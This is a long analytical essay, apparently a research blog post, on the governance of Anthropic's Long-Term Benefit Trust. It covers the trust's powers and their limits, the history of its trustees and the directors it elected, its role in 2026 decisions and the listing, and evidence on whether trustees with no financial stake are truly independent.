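Mowshowitz, who went through the whole filing, reads it as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. That would explain why Anthropic created a class of stock that is worth nothing and hardly ever votes. His reading is also compatible with Popular AI's description. If the co-founders need the employees' agreement to remove a protection, the employees are a check on the co-founders. But if nobody else has to agree, the same rule lets the two groups remove the protection together.

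Mowshowitz's reading needs two qualifications. The founders and employees may be able to change or end the trust's rights and then get different directors, but no class of stock can overrule a particular board decision, such as a vote to delay a model. Employees also won't necessarily vote with the founders. Many own shares that would gain from a profitable release, but some joined Anthropic because they worry about unsafe AI. The founders would have to persuade enough employees to vote to weaken the company's best-known safeguard, and losing that vote would be a public embarrassment.

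Anthropic has planned for the trust's share to disappear. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters report, the company wrote that such provisions preserve "long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

The usual way to remove an individual trustee is for her colleagues not to renew her one-year term. KSL reports that Daniela Amodei is to sit on the board committee that gets advance notice of new trustees, so the co-founders will at least know who is joining. Stockholders who want to remove particular trustees would have to use whatever power the Trust Agreement gives them, or go to court.

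### Who can take the trustees to court

In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can sue trustees who misuse their powers. Anthropic's trust is meant to benefit roughly everyone alive, and the law does not let the general public sue to enforce it. The drafter of a purpose trust therefore has to specify who can. According to Morley and colleagues, the 2023 agreement gave that right to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who had held enough of its equity for long enough.

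Stein-Perlman suspected that this gave Anthropic or its investors a second way to disempower the trustees, but he was probably too suspicious. Enforcing a trust means asking a judge to hold the trustees to their duties, and a judge who finds that they met those duties has no reason to intervene, however much their decision cost. But those duties include balancing investors' returns against the public's interests, so a stockholder could argue that trustees who stopped a very profitable release had ignored investors. Even if she lost, the lawsuit could make the trustees' lives unpleasant for a year.

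The more serious problem is that the people who can sue have more reason to object to cautious trustees than to lax ones. Stockholders have an obvious reason to go to court if the trustees are too cautious, but they profit if the trustees are too lax and elect directors who approve whatever management wants. A stockholder who cared about safety could sue over lax trustees if she and her allies owned enough stock, but the general public could not.

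Anthropic can also sue the trustees, but its board would decide whether to do so, and executives who wanted a lawsuit would normally need the support of at least one director whom the trustees had chosen. In a dispute about excessive caution, long-standing stockholders such as the co-founders are therefore more likely to sue than the company is. Most people who bought shares on the Nasdaq in November would not meet any substantial holding period, if the current agreement still has one.

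### If the trust halts a release and the founders object

Suppose a new Claude model is nearly ready and the co-founders want to release it. Two of the trust's four directors agree, so the board favours release five to two. The trustees think the company should wait.

The trustees move first, and three of the four in office must agree. They could remove two directors who favour release and elect two people likely to vote for delay. Delaware law ordinarily lets stockholders act by written consent without a meeting, and since the trust holds the only Class T share, the trustees might need only a day. But they must already have found their candidates. If they remove two directors without replacing them, the board has three members who favour release and two who do not, and the release goes ahead.

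Filling one of the seats also requires another party's approval. If one of the two removed directors held that seat and that party withheld its approval of a successor, the new board would split three to three, and a tied vote would not stop a release.

If both new directors take their seats, the board can meet within days and vote four to three to halt the release. The co-founders, wanting to reverse the decision, can't use their majority of the general vote to remove the directors who outvoted them. They might try to use it to change the bylaws instead, because Delaware law allows bylaws to require more than a simple majority of directors for a decision. If five of the seven had to agree, the trust's majority of four could no longer decide alone. Anthropic's structure is elaborate enough that its drafters presumably foresaw this and protected the bylaws against it, but if they didn't, the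 gap is serious.

Amending the charter is harder. Under Delaware law the board must propose an amendment before stockholders can vote on it, and the four directors who had just halted the release would not propose to abolish the trust's rights. A change that harms one class's special rights also needs that class's approval, and the trust is the only holder of its class. The co-founders would need a way around both the board and the trust, such as the failsafe. If Mowshowitz is right, they would then turn to the employees.

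The time this takes depends on who votes. Delaware law requires at least ten days' notice for a meeting of public stockholders. If the vote is on something unusual, a listed company generally also has to file its materials with the Securities and Exchange Commission at least ten days before sending them out, so the minimum is about three weeks, and two months is more realistic. The co-founders would also need someone with the authority to call the meeting, and the board, which usually has that authority, is against them. A vote confined to the co-founders' company and the employees might take only days if the rules let them vote in writing.

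To release the model, the winners of that vote would still need to replace the trustees or cancel the Class T share, then remove the directors who favoured delay, fill their seats, and hold another board meeting. The halt would ordinarily remain in force until that meeting.

Either side could go to Delaware's Court of Chancery in the meantime. The court has a fast procedure for deciding who a company's rightful directors are, and it often orders the company to do nothing out of the ordinary until it rules. Anthropic releases a new Claude model every few months, so lawyers could dispute whether a release would be out of the ordinary.

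The override is a greater threat to a long pause than to a short delay. If the trustees wanted only two months of extra tests, they might well get them, since an override that depends on public stockholders would take about that long. If they wanted to stop the release for a year, the co-founders would have plenty of time to change the trust. A trust that lost its powers this way would not have them for the next model either. Trustees who foresee this might give way on a model that worries them slightly in order to keep their powers for one that worries them a great deal. Stein-Perlman's fourth premise allows for this kind of restraint, which may be sensible each time and still result in the trust never acting.

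### When fewer than three co-founders remain

The co-founders' veto over an override would end, along with the Class F share, once too few of them remained at Anthropic. According to KSL, the board would then divide into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms and one group up for election each year.

Companies once commonly used such staggered terms to discourage hostile takeovers, because a buyer who acquires most of the stock has to wait years to replace all the directors. A buyer of Anthropic would face that delay for the three general seats and could not win the other four as long as the trust lasts.

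Staggered terms could also weaken the trust. Under Delaware law, stockholders can remove directors on a staggered board only for good cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the charter provides otherwise. A disagreement about safety is not good cause, so the trust could replace a director in the middle of a dispute only if the charter preserved that power. Otherwise it would have to choose directors even more carefully, since it might be unable to remove a bad choice for three years.

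Any override by general vote would then depend on public investors. If the threshold is a large share of all outstanding votes, it would be very hard to reach without the big investment funds, and most attempts would fail for lack of interest. If it is a share of the votes cast, a determined group could reach it much more easily. Employees might still have a say through Class E stock, but the co-founders would no longer be there as a group to seek or refuse their help.

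KSL reports that, as a last precaution, the directors would still have to follow the "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose" even if somebody who does not share Anthropic's mission got hold of the Class T stock. But those provisions let the directors decide how to weigh profit against the public's interests, so a new owner who cared only about returns would have little difficulty finding directors who could satisfy the provisions.

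## What the trust has done since 2023

So far the trust has mostly used its share to put people on Anthropic's board, often months after it gained the right to do so. It has elected three directors and almost certainly a fourth. Four of its five original trustees have left. Much less is public about the advice the trustees give management or what they did when Anthropic had to choose between caution and money.

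### The directors it has elected

| Director | Background | Joined the board | How long the trust could have filled the seat | Position in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Co-founder and chief executive of Confluent, a data software company | May 2024 | Five months or more | Resigned 22 May 2026; seat empty |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | About ten months | In office |
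| Chris Liddell (probably the trust's choice) | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; White House official in Donald Trump's first term | 13 February 2026 | About fifteen months | In office |
| Vas Narasimhan | Physician and chief executive of Novartis | 14 April 2026 | About two months | In office |

The waiting times are estimates based on the timetable the press reported in 2024, Zinner's date for the fourth seat, and the assumption that the trust filled its seats in order.

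Liddell's entry is the doubtful one, because Anthropic credited the trust with choosing Kreps and Hastings but did not say who chose him. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics who has followed the trust on LessWrong, first inferred that the trust had chosen Liddell, then decided that Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei, the company's president, as the trust's fourth director. The later count by loops fits the present structure better. If Kingston was right about the spring, though, the trust's majority at that time included her.

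None of the four made a career in AI safety. All have held top jobs at large companies, which is useful experience on the board of a business growing as fast as Anthropic. Hastings had also shown an interest in AI's wider effects, giving Bowdoin College $50 million for work on AI and humanity shortly before he joined. In Narasimhan's case, Anthropic published a reason from the trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, said Narasimhan had spent his career "stewarding breakthrough science responsibly". Daniela Amodei said he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. A drug company can't sell a medicine until a regulator accepts the evidence from its trials, so Narasimhan is at least used to waiting for safety data, though as someone who wants the medicine approved.

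His arrival gave the trust's directors a majority, which they lost 38 days later when Kreps resigned on 22 May. loops presumes that the reason was a conflict of interest. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report dated 27 October, still listed a vacancy on the board. The two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital, held the three seats that the trust does not fill, so the trust's directors made up half the board when Anthropic filed for its listing.

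It is hard to think of a good reason for leaving the seat empty that long, since choosing directors is the trust's main job and it loses its majority with a single seat empty. A careful search for a director of a company this large could take several months, particularly if candidates have to give up conflicting interests, and the trustees may not have wanted to rush a choice just before the listing.

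### Who the trustees have been

| Trustee | Main position when appointed | Joined | Left | Stated reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute | September 2023 | December 2023 | To avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | September 2023 | April 2024 | To lead AI safety work at the US AI Safety Institute |
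| Kanika Bahl | Head of the aid organisation Evidence Action | September 2023 | January 2026 | End of term |
| Zachary Robinson | Interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US | September 2023 | January 2026 | End of term |
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | September 2023 | – | – |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | – | – |
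| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January 2026 | August 2026 | To become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer |
| Ben Bernanke | Fellow at the Brookings Institution; former Federal Reserve chair | July 2026 | – | – |
| Christopher Stubbs | Professor of physics and astronomy at Harvard | October 2026 | – | – |

The trust has not had its full five trustees since Matheny left in December 2023. After Christiano left, it had three for more than a year. It had three again for most of the first half of 2026, and again between Cuéllar's departure and Stubbs's arrival. One place was still open in late October.

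Each of the four directors joined the board while the trust had only three trustees, so two people could have decided any of those appointments. Shah is the only person who was a trustee for all four. Of the others who were trustees for at least one appointment, only Fontaine remains. Bahl and Robinson have left, and Cuéllar now works for Anthropic. Bernanke and Stubbs had not added anyone to the board by late October.

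Trustees also serve part-time. Shah runs an international health organisation, Fontaine runs a research institute and Stubbs is still on Harvard's faculty. That may be partly why seats stay empty. It also limits how closely three or four people can follow a company that releases new models every few months.

Cuéllar served as a trustee for about seven months before becoming an executive at Anthropic, the company he had been helping to oversee. When he joined the trust, Anthropic (2026) quoted Shah as saying that AI was becoming "a defining factor in geopolitical competition" and that the trust needed people who understood it. By August, management wanted the same expertise. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*, connected his new job with the company's disputes with Washington over a Pentagon blacklist and export controls. Nothing public suggests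 that he planned the move while he was a trustee, but he was in office when the trust chose Narasimhan and, probably, Liddell.

Stubbs had already dealt with Anthropic as a customer. As adviser on generative AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, he helped secure its access to Claude and other models, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). Less than three weeks before he became a trustee, the faculty announced that he was leaving that role.

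### The loss of AI safety specialists

When the trust began, Christiano was its clearest expert on AI safety. He had helped develop the method of training AI models from human feedback, and his research centre studied how to stop AI systems from pursuing aims their makers did not intend. Matheny had run the research agency of the American intelligence services, so he was closer to a security official, but he had also worked for years on catastrophic risks from technology. Both men left the trust before it announced its first director.

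Stein-Perlman, who had questioned the trust's powers in 2024, also questioned its expertise. In a comment that Kingston quotes, he called it "maybe quite concerning" if the two safety experts had left without being replaced by others and the trust was also electing directors from outside the field. He was disappointed that Anthropic had not disclosed their departure earlier. The board lost a member with relevant knowledge at about the same time. When Anthropic announced Kreps's appointment, it said that Luke Muehlhauser, who handled AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, was leaving the board to concentrate on his work there.

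Two years later the pattern looked much the same. Kingston thought the trust in mid-2026 represented foreign policy and economic disruption well, but the problem of losing control of AI systems less well. Mowshowitz, after reading the registration statement, wrote that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

The trustees and the company have explained why they chose each trustee, but have said less about the expertise they left out. Shah said Fontaine's experience would help the trust guide Anthropic through AI's effects on global security. In the same announcement, Anthropic said the trustees had a mixture of backgrounds because of AI's likely effects on health, security and democratic institutions. Bernanke brought knowledge of how economies react to shocks, and Anthropic said it chose trustees for expertise "across a wide range of areas". Kahn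 reported that Daniela Amodei praised Stubbs for following evidence even when it went against his field's prevailing wisdom. These are reasonable grounds for each appointment, but they don't explain why the trust has a central banker, an astrophysicist and a vacant place, but nobody who studies how AI models deceive their testers.

One defence is that the trustees' main job is to judge people. Trustees can put questions to Anthropic's many safety researchers, but the company's staff probably know less than Fontaine does about how governments behave in a crisis. Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair, knows what it is like to make an unpopular decision that markets will react badly to, and he is famous enough that his resignation would be noticed. *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (Stan, 2026) called him a heavyweight for a structure that critics still question.

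It is also unfair to call the newer trustees indifferent to the larger dangers of AI. Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superhuman AI whose title states its argument. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government on defence and technology, so he should be able to tell when a technical argument is weak.

But this doesn't fully answer the criticism. A trustee may have to decide whether a director has been too trusting about a safety test. Christiano could have read the results and seen which experiment was missing. A very intelligent economist would probably have to ask someone, and would first need to realize that something might be missing.

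The trust's need for independence may be part of the difficulty. AI safety is a small field, and many of its senior people work for AI companies, for governments that may regulate them, or for organisations that test their models. Matheny and Christiano both left the trust because of work elsewhere. Still, the trust needed only one or two people and has had since 2024 to find them.

Anthropic's description of the trust has not kept up with changes in its membership. In 2023 the company listed AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise, which was accurate because Christiano was a trustee. In its October 2026 registration statement, Anthropic still said it intended the trust to be a body of people "with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". By then the trustees were Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs, and none of them had made AI safety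 his main profession.

### Two decisions in February 2026

It would be hard to hide the trust electing or removing a director, because the company has to name new directors sooner or later and people would notice if one were removed. If no such change has become public, that is fairly good evidence that it did not happen. Private advice to management, however, need not leave any public trace.

That makes it difficult to judge the trust's part in the two recent decisions where caution most obviously conflicted with making money. In the last week of February 2026, Anthropic loosened one safety promise and accepted a serious commercial risk to keep another.

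On 24 February Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. Since 2023 the policy had committed the company to pause if a model became too capable for its safeguards. In the new version, Anthropic dropped that commitment in most circumstances and promised to report regularly on the risks of its models. It argued that a pause would help nobody if less careful rivals carried on. This argument has some merit, but a company that pauses only when its competitors do has given up much of what made the original promise unusual.

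Under the previous version of the policy, the board approved changes after consulting the trust, so the trustees could give an opinion on the rewrite but could not forbid it. Anthropic presumably did consult them, but their answer is not public.

The board had six members that week, and the trust had probably chosen three of them. Liddell had been on the board for eleven days. If all three had opposed the rewrite, the vote would have been tied. Dario Amodei could then have broken the tie, provided the charter already contained the rule that loops found in October. If the trust had already filled its fourth seat, its directors could have voted the rewrite down, though nothing suggests that any of them wanted to.

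The trustees at the time were Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar, and Cuéllar had been in office for five weeks. Bahl and Robinson had left in January. In the statement Anthropic published as he left, Robinson said he was impressed by how far the commitment to safety and public benefit "has endured as Anthropic has scaled and evolved". A rewrite on this scale takes months to prepare, so he may have known it was coming and thought it sensible. Or the trustees may have heard about it late.

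The trustees probably accepted the change. The same three were in office when the trust appointed Narasimhan seven weeks later, and Shah and Daniela Amodei both welcomed him warmly in the company's announcement. This is weak evidence, because they could have been polite in a press release even after a disagreement. Any objection the trustees made did not change the result. If they made none, they were not merely inactive but agreed with management about a promise that many outsiders had thought important.

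The trust may have gained a useful power since then. *The Filing*, a thesythesis.ai blog post about the listing, says the trust can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. The trustees are part-time and include no safety specialist, so they need assessments that the company's own staff did not write. It is unclear whether they have ever requested a review.

Two days after the rewrite, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It would not remove its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In response, the government told federal agencies to stop using Claude. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which threatened the company's sales to defence contractors.

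Dario Amodei announced the refusal in his own name, and it is not known whether he asked the trustees first. Fontaine would have been an obvious person to ask, since he had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department and had spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. But even if he was closely involved, the episode would be weak evidence about whether the trust can restrain management, because management had already chosen the cautious side. It is better evidence about the executives, who risked a good deal of revenue without any visible pressure from the trust.

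thesythesis.ai took a darker view, writing that the Pentagon "captured the mission before Wall Street had a chance". That is a strange verdict on a demand Anthropic refused. It is true, though, that the trust's powers work inside the company, and electing directors is not much use against a government that can cancel contracts and discourage other customers.

### The trust's part in the listing

Anthropic's decision to sell shares to the public was slower and less dramatic, but it may matter more. A listed company has to report its sales every quarter to investors who can sell within seconds. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) argued that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release "survives a missed revenue target". In early December, a little over two weeks after Anthropic's listing, nobody could know whether it would.

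The directors chosen by the trust had a part in the listing. American securities law requires a majority of a company's directors to sign its registration statement. Anthropic had six directors, so at least four had to sign, and at least one of them must have held a seat filled by the trust. In practice, all of a company's directors usually sign.

The statement they signed was not especially cautious. As Mowshowitz read it, Anthropic said that it would not slow frontier development on its own, and that its business would lose to rivals unless it got AI to improve AI. He also thought the statement played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. Signing makes a director legally answerable for a filing's accuracy, but doesn't prove that she likes every plan in it. Still, a director who thought the strategy reckless would have had a good opportunity to refuse.

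One of the trust's four seats requires additional approval from the nominating committee of Anthropic's board, a rule the trustees may themselves have had to agree to. According to 凤凰网, the committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for that seat, or its decision to remove the person who holds it without alleging misconduct. The employees then vote on the matter. Management therefore cannot keep the seat empty just by refusing, but the trust is not guaranteed to get its way.

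It is unclear when this rule began. If it was new at the listing, it reduced the special rights of the trust's share, so the trust would ordinarily have had to consent. The trustees would then have accepted a limit on their own power instead of using one of their few real vetoes to block it. They might have had good reasons, such as getting something in return or believing that the employees would usually support them. But if the Voting Agreement already restricted the trust's choices, as loops suspected, the trustees may have given up nothing new in 2026.

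### Removals and public opposition

The trust does not appear to have removed a director. Of the four it has probably elected, three were still in office in late October, and Kreps resigned. Somebody may have encouraged him to go, but if loops is right about a conflict of interest, that would be enough to explain his resignation. Muehlhauser's departure in 2024 was also a resignation, for work elsewhere.

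There is no well-known case of the trustees publicly opposing management either. The trustees Anthropic quotes in its announcements all speak well of the company, and Bahl and Robinson did so even as they left, but a company is unlikely to include criticism of itself in its own announcements. A trustee with serious doubts would be more likely to raise them privately, which might well be more effective.

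Anthropic has not offered an example of the trust restraining it. When Bernanke joined, less than five months after the events of February, Anthropic described the trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI" but did not mention a decision that the trust had changed. The one specific task it gave Bernanke was to help with the company's economic research. He is well qualified for that, but it is closer to a consultant's work than an overseer's.

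Outsiders should learn a little more from now on. A company listed in the United States generally has four business days to disclose that a director has left, and if the director resigned over a disagreement about how the company operates, the company must describe the disagreement. Kreps left six months too early for that rule to apply. The rule covers only directors, so a trustee who resigned in protest would still have to make that public herself.

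## What having no financial stake means, and whether it makes trustees independent

Anthropic's claim that the trust is independent is mainly about money. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust as "an independent body of financially disinterested trustees". A person is financially disinterested if she does not personally gain or lose from changes in the company's value. This test could apply to the trust as a legal body, to the trustees, or to the directors they elect. Anthropic claims that the trust and the trustees are financially disinterested, but does not claim this of the directors, who are the only ones of the three with a vote on what the company does.

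### The trust, the trustees and the directors

The trust itself has no financial stake, since its share has no economic rights and, unlike the OpenAI Foundation, it has no endowment to protect. But it still has running costs, which the share can't cover because it pays nothing. Morley and colleagues mention an agreement that gives the trustees access to the company's resources. The trust therefore probably depends on Anthropic for its expenses, though not on Anthropic's share price.

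Anthropic said in January, when Cuéllar joined the trust, that trustees had no financial stake in the company. When Bernanke joined later, it said that they own none of its equity, take no share of its profits, and are "compensated only for their time and service". Both statements describe trustees while they are in office, and neither covers what a trustee's spouse owns, what her pension fund buys, or whether she may later take a job at Anthropic that comes with stock.

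"Disinterested" has a weaker legal meaning for directors, since Delaware law doesn't count owning stock in a public benefit corporation as a conflict of interest for its directors. Outside directors of large American companies typically earn a little over $300,000 a year, more than half of it in stock. Rijo lists an agreement on directors' pay among the contracts Anthropic filed with its registration statement. Anthropic's description of the Class T directors doesn't promise that they will own no stock, so the company could pay them in stock like other directors.

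### How trustees get their seats, and how they keep them

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, after what Anthropic described as a year of searching and interviewing. Since then, the trustees have chosen their own successors, which Morley and colleagues compare to the way a hospital's directors replace themselves. An Administrative Trustee, a Delaware trust institution, has the narrow job of keeping the arrangement under Delaware law and plays no part in choosing Anthropic's directors.

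The lawyers wrote that the one-year terms make trustees face frequent re-evaluation by their peers. A trustee who stops attending or turns out to have poor judgment can lose their seat within months without anyone having to prove misconduct, and so can a trustee whose judgment is good but unwelcome to the others.

The company also has a say in who becomes a trustee. Under the 2023 arrangement, the trustees had to consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new trustees and consider their views. In its 2026 announcements, Anthropic still said that the trustees choose new members "in consultation with" the company. But the company has no veto. The trustees could appoint a well-known critic of Anthropic even if Dario Amodei told them she would be impossible to work with.

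I would not expect that to happen often, though, and neither should the reader.

The trustees need management's cooperation to do their work, and a quarrel over an appointment would make that cooperation harder to get. Daniela Amodei publicly praised all three people who joined in 2026. Outsiders cannot tell whether she liked the trustees' choices or the trustees avoided people she would not like.

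Anthropic gave no figure for trustees' pay when it announced Bernanke's appointment. The money presumably comes from the company. A flat fee doesn't rise when a model sells well, so it threatens a trustee's independence much less than stock would. But it does give her a reason to keep her seat, and a larger fee gives her a stronger one. A fee of $50,000 would hardly matter to a former Federal Reserve chair, but $500,000, more than many heads of charities earn, might make a trustee reluctant to annoy the colleagues who renew her term.

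### The argument from disinterest to independence

Spelled out, Anthropic's argument for trustees without a stake runs roughly as follows:

- A financial stake in a company biases a person's judgment about caution that would cost the company money.
- The trustees have no such stake.
- Their judgment is therefore free of that bias.
- The directors they choose will carry this judgment into the company's decisions.

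The argument's conclusion is only that trustees lack one particular bias, and they could still have many others. But it depends on the ambitious assumption that this lack of bias will carry over to the directors they elect, who have their own duties and perhaps their own shares.

### How a stake affects judgment

A stockholder has a financial reason to avoid disasters, since a bad enough one would ruin her company. Suppose that releasing an untested model two months early would raise Anthropic's value by 5%, but has some probability *p* of causing a disaster that destroys the company and does a hundred times as much damage to everyone else. A stockholder who thinks only of her shares gains from the early release if 0.05 × (1 − *p*) is greater than *p*, which holds when *p* is below about 4.8%. Someone who counts everybody's losses needs 0.05 × (1 − *p*) to be greater than 101 × *p*, so she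 would release early only if *p* were below about 0.05%.

If the chance of disaster is 10%, the stockholder and the public both want to wait. If it is 1%, the stockholder wants to release the model, but the public should want her not to. In this example, a stake makes a person tolerate about a hundred times too much risk, but only because most of the damage falls on other people. Stockholders already have good reason to be careful about failures that would mainly hurt Anthropic itself, such as a model losing customers' files.

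The example assumes everyone knows the probability. In practice, the directors and trustees would have to estimate it from ambiguous test results, and psychologists have found that people's interests affect their estimates even when they try to be accurate.

*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged the accounts in several ambiguous cases. Some imagined that the company had hired them, and others that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company were on average 30% more likely to conclude that its accounts followed the rules, even though nobody had actually hired them and no fee depended on their answer. In a related experiment, students playing auditors were still biased in private estimates that the researchers rewarded for accuracy, which suggests that the students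 believed their own judgments.

Self-interest seems to bias people while they read the evidence. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of people negotiate a settlement in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. When participants learned their side before reading the case materials, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Both groups had the same facts and the same money at stake, so those who already knew their side apparently read the facts in its favour. This supports keeping shares away from trustees from the start, rather than just asking them to set their interests aside when a hard decision arises.

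A simpler remedy would be to let overseers own shares and disclose them. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Advisers who could examine a jar of coins closely suggested a value to people who saw it only briefly. Advisers suggested $16.48 on average when their pay depended on accuracy, $20.16 when they earned more if the other person guessed high, and $24.16 when they also had to disclose that incentive. Disclosure seems to have made the advisers feel freer to exaggerate, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. Valuing coins is very different from overseeing AI safety, but the result counts in favour of removing a stake instead of disclosing it.

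The best evidence on real overseers comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to check some of their readings. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less.

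The researchers in Gujarat changed several things at once, so their experiment does not prove that Anthropic's design works. The trust shares some of those changes, since the company does not pick the trustees and cannot pay them more for a favourable verdict. But their pay probably still comes from the company they oversee, nobody rechecks a sample of their judgments, and nobody can pay them for having been right about a risk that may take ten years to appear. The experiment is good evidence for changing an overseer's whole set of incentives, but weaker evidence for the effect of removing one of them.

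### Ties other than equity

A trustee who owns no Anthropic stock may still have reasons to please the company. The clearest is the prospect of a job there, since Cuéllar has already moved from the trust to an executive post at Anthropic. If the trust has a waiting period for such moves, it did not prevent this one. Companies like Anthropic ordinarily give senior executives stock, so a trustee who takes such a job can quickly acquire the kind of stake that trustees are forbidden to hold.

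Credit analysts, who rate how likely companies are to repay their debts, sometimes go to work for a company they have rated. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies, and found that the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they moved. The finding is not evidence about Cuéllar's own conduct, but it suggests that a rule against owning shares is incomplete without a rule about jobs, since a trustee who hopes for an executive post has something to gain from the company's goodwill. A ban on taking a job at the company for two years or so would be easy to write, though it might put off mid-career candidates.

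Yearly reappointment puts trustees under pressure from their colleagues rather than from the company. Longer terms without renewal would free an unpopular trustee from that pressure, but they would also keep bad trustees in office longer.

Trustees also rely on Anthropic for most of what they know about it. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees have broad power to request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding an expense that clearly exceeds the benefit. These exceptions are reasonable, but the company has the documents, so it decides first whether an exception applies. A trustee can't easily challenge the company for withholding a report if she has no idea the report exists.

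Even if trustees had full access, management would still select much of the evidence they see. Suppose the staff run 40 tests on a model, 37 of which go well, and write a summary that discusses the other three in a paragraph near the end. Every sentence could be true, but an unbiased trustee who read only the summary would take on some of the outlook of the people who wrote it, many of whom own stock. Having no financial stake helps her judge the evidence she sees, but it doesn't affect what she is shown.

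Social ties can have a similar effect. *It Pays to Have Friends* (Hwang and Kim, 2009) examined the boards of the hundred largest American companies for links between directors and chief executives, such as a shared home region, university or military background. By the usual financial and family criteria, 87% of the boards were independent, but only 62% were when social ties were also counted. Boards that were independent in both senses paid their chief executives less and were more likely to replace them after poor results. These findings are correlations, and weak boards may simply attract chief executives' friends, but the findings give some reason to doubt that financial criteria capture everything that affects independence.

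According to Morley and colleagues, the trust's designers aimed for both independence and "a close working relationship between the company and the Trust". Trustees who advise executives and meet researchers learn things that a distant body would miss. But trustees may also come to like the people they work with, and find it harder to believe that those people are about to do something reckless.

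A shared theory of how to make AI safe may limit trustees' independence more than friendship does. A trustee who accepts the founders' view that Anthropic must lead commercially to lead on safety has a reason to approve a risky release even if she earns nothing from it, because a delay would weaken the company she thinks the world needs. She may be correct. But her belief still inclines her toward approval, as owning stock would, and people who reject that view are presumably less likely to become trustees or to want to.

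Having no financial stake usefully frees trustees from a bias towards profit, but concern for their reputations can still bias them towards caution. If Claude helped someone cause a catastrophe, the trustees would be publicly blamed, whereas few people would thank them for a profitable quarter. They may therefore be more cautious than the public would want, and might, for instance, favour delaying a model that would speed up medical research.

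### A trustee whose index fund buys Anthropic

Before November, a trustee who was not offered Anthropic stock did not own any. Now that the company has listed on the Nasdaq, she may acquire some without doing anything, through an index fund she already holds. Such a fund buys the shares of every company on a list, usually in proportion to their market value, and millions of Americans keep their retirement savings in these funds.

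Suppose a trustee has $1 million in a fund that tracks the whole American stock market, which is worth about $70 trillion. Such funds generally count only the shares that are free to trade. If those are the shares Anthropic and its stockholders sold in the offering, worth about $93.5 billion, Anthropic makes up about 0.13% of the fund, and the trustee has roughly $1,300 in the company. She would lose less than $700 if Anthropic's share price fell by half. Her exposure would grow as restrictions on other holders expired. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that reporters expected in October, with every share counted, she would have about $21,000 in Anthropic and lose about $11,000 if the price halved.

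By a strict definition, she now has a financial stake. She still holds no Anthropic equity in her own name, because the fund owns the shares, so the company's statement about trustees would remain literally true. She had some exposure even before the listing, because her fund already owned shares in Amazon and Google, both large shareholders in Anthropic.

The fund also holds several of Anthropic's competitors. If Anthropic delays a model and customers go to Google instead, the trustee loses on one holding and gains on another. Her interest in a decision that affects only Anthropic is therefore even smaller than the figures show, but it is larger for a decision that affects the whole industry. A trustee with her savings in American shares could lose a noticeable part of them if a law slowed every AI company, which would give her a stake in deciding whether Anthropic should support such a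 law. Almost anyone with a pension is in this position, and excluding them all would leave very few candidates.

American federal ethics rules sensibly let officials own any amount of broadly diversified funds, but limit their shares in any single company their decisions affect, generally to $15,000. A similar rule for the trust would allow the index fund and forbid both Anthropic shares and a fund that invests only in AI companies. A trustee who held the index fund would still have some financial interest, but $1,300 is unlikely to determine her view of a catastrophic risk.

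### A charity that receives Anthropic stock

In a hypothetical case, a trustee owns no shares or funds but runs a charity with an annual budget of $50 million. An Anthropic employee gives the charity a million Class A shares, worth $83 million at the offering price. Some charities do own Anthropic stock. Rijo found two, and Dario Amodei can cast the votes attached to their shares. Such a charity is the opposite of the trust because it has money in Anthropic but no say over it.

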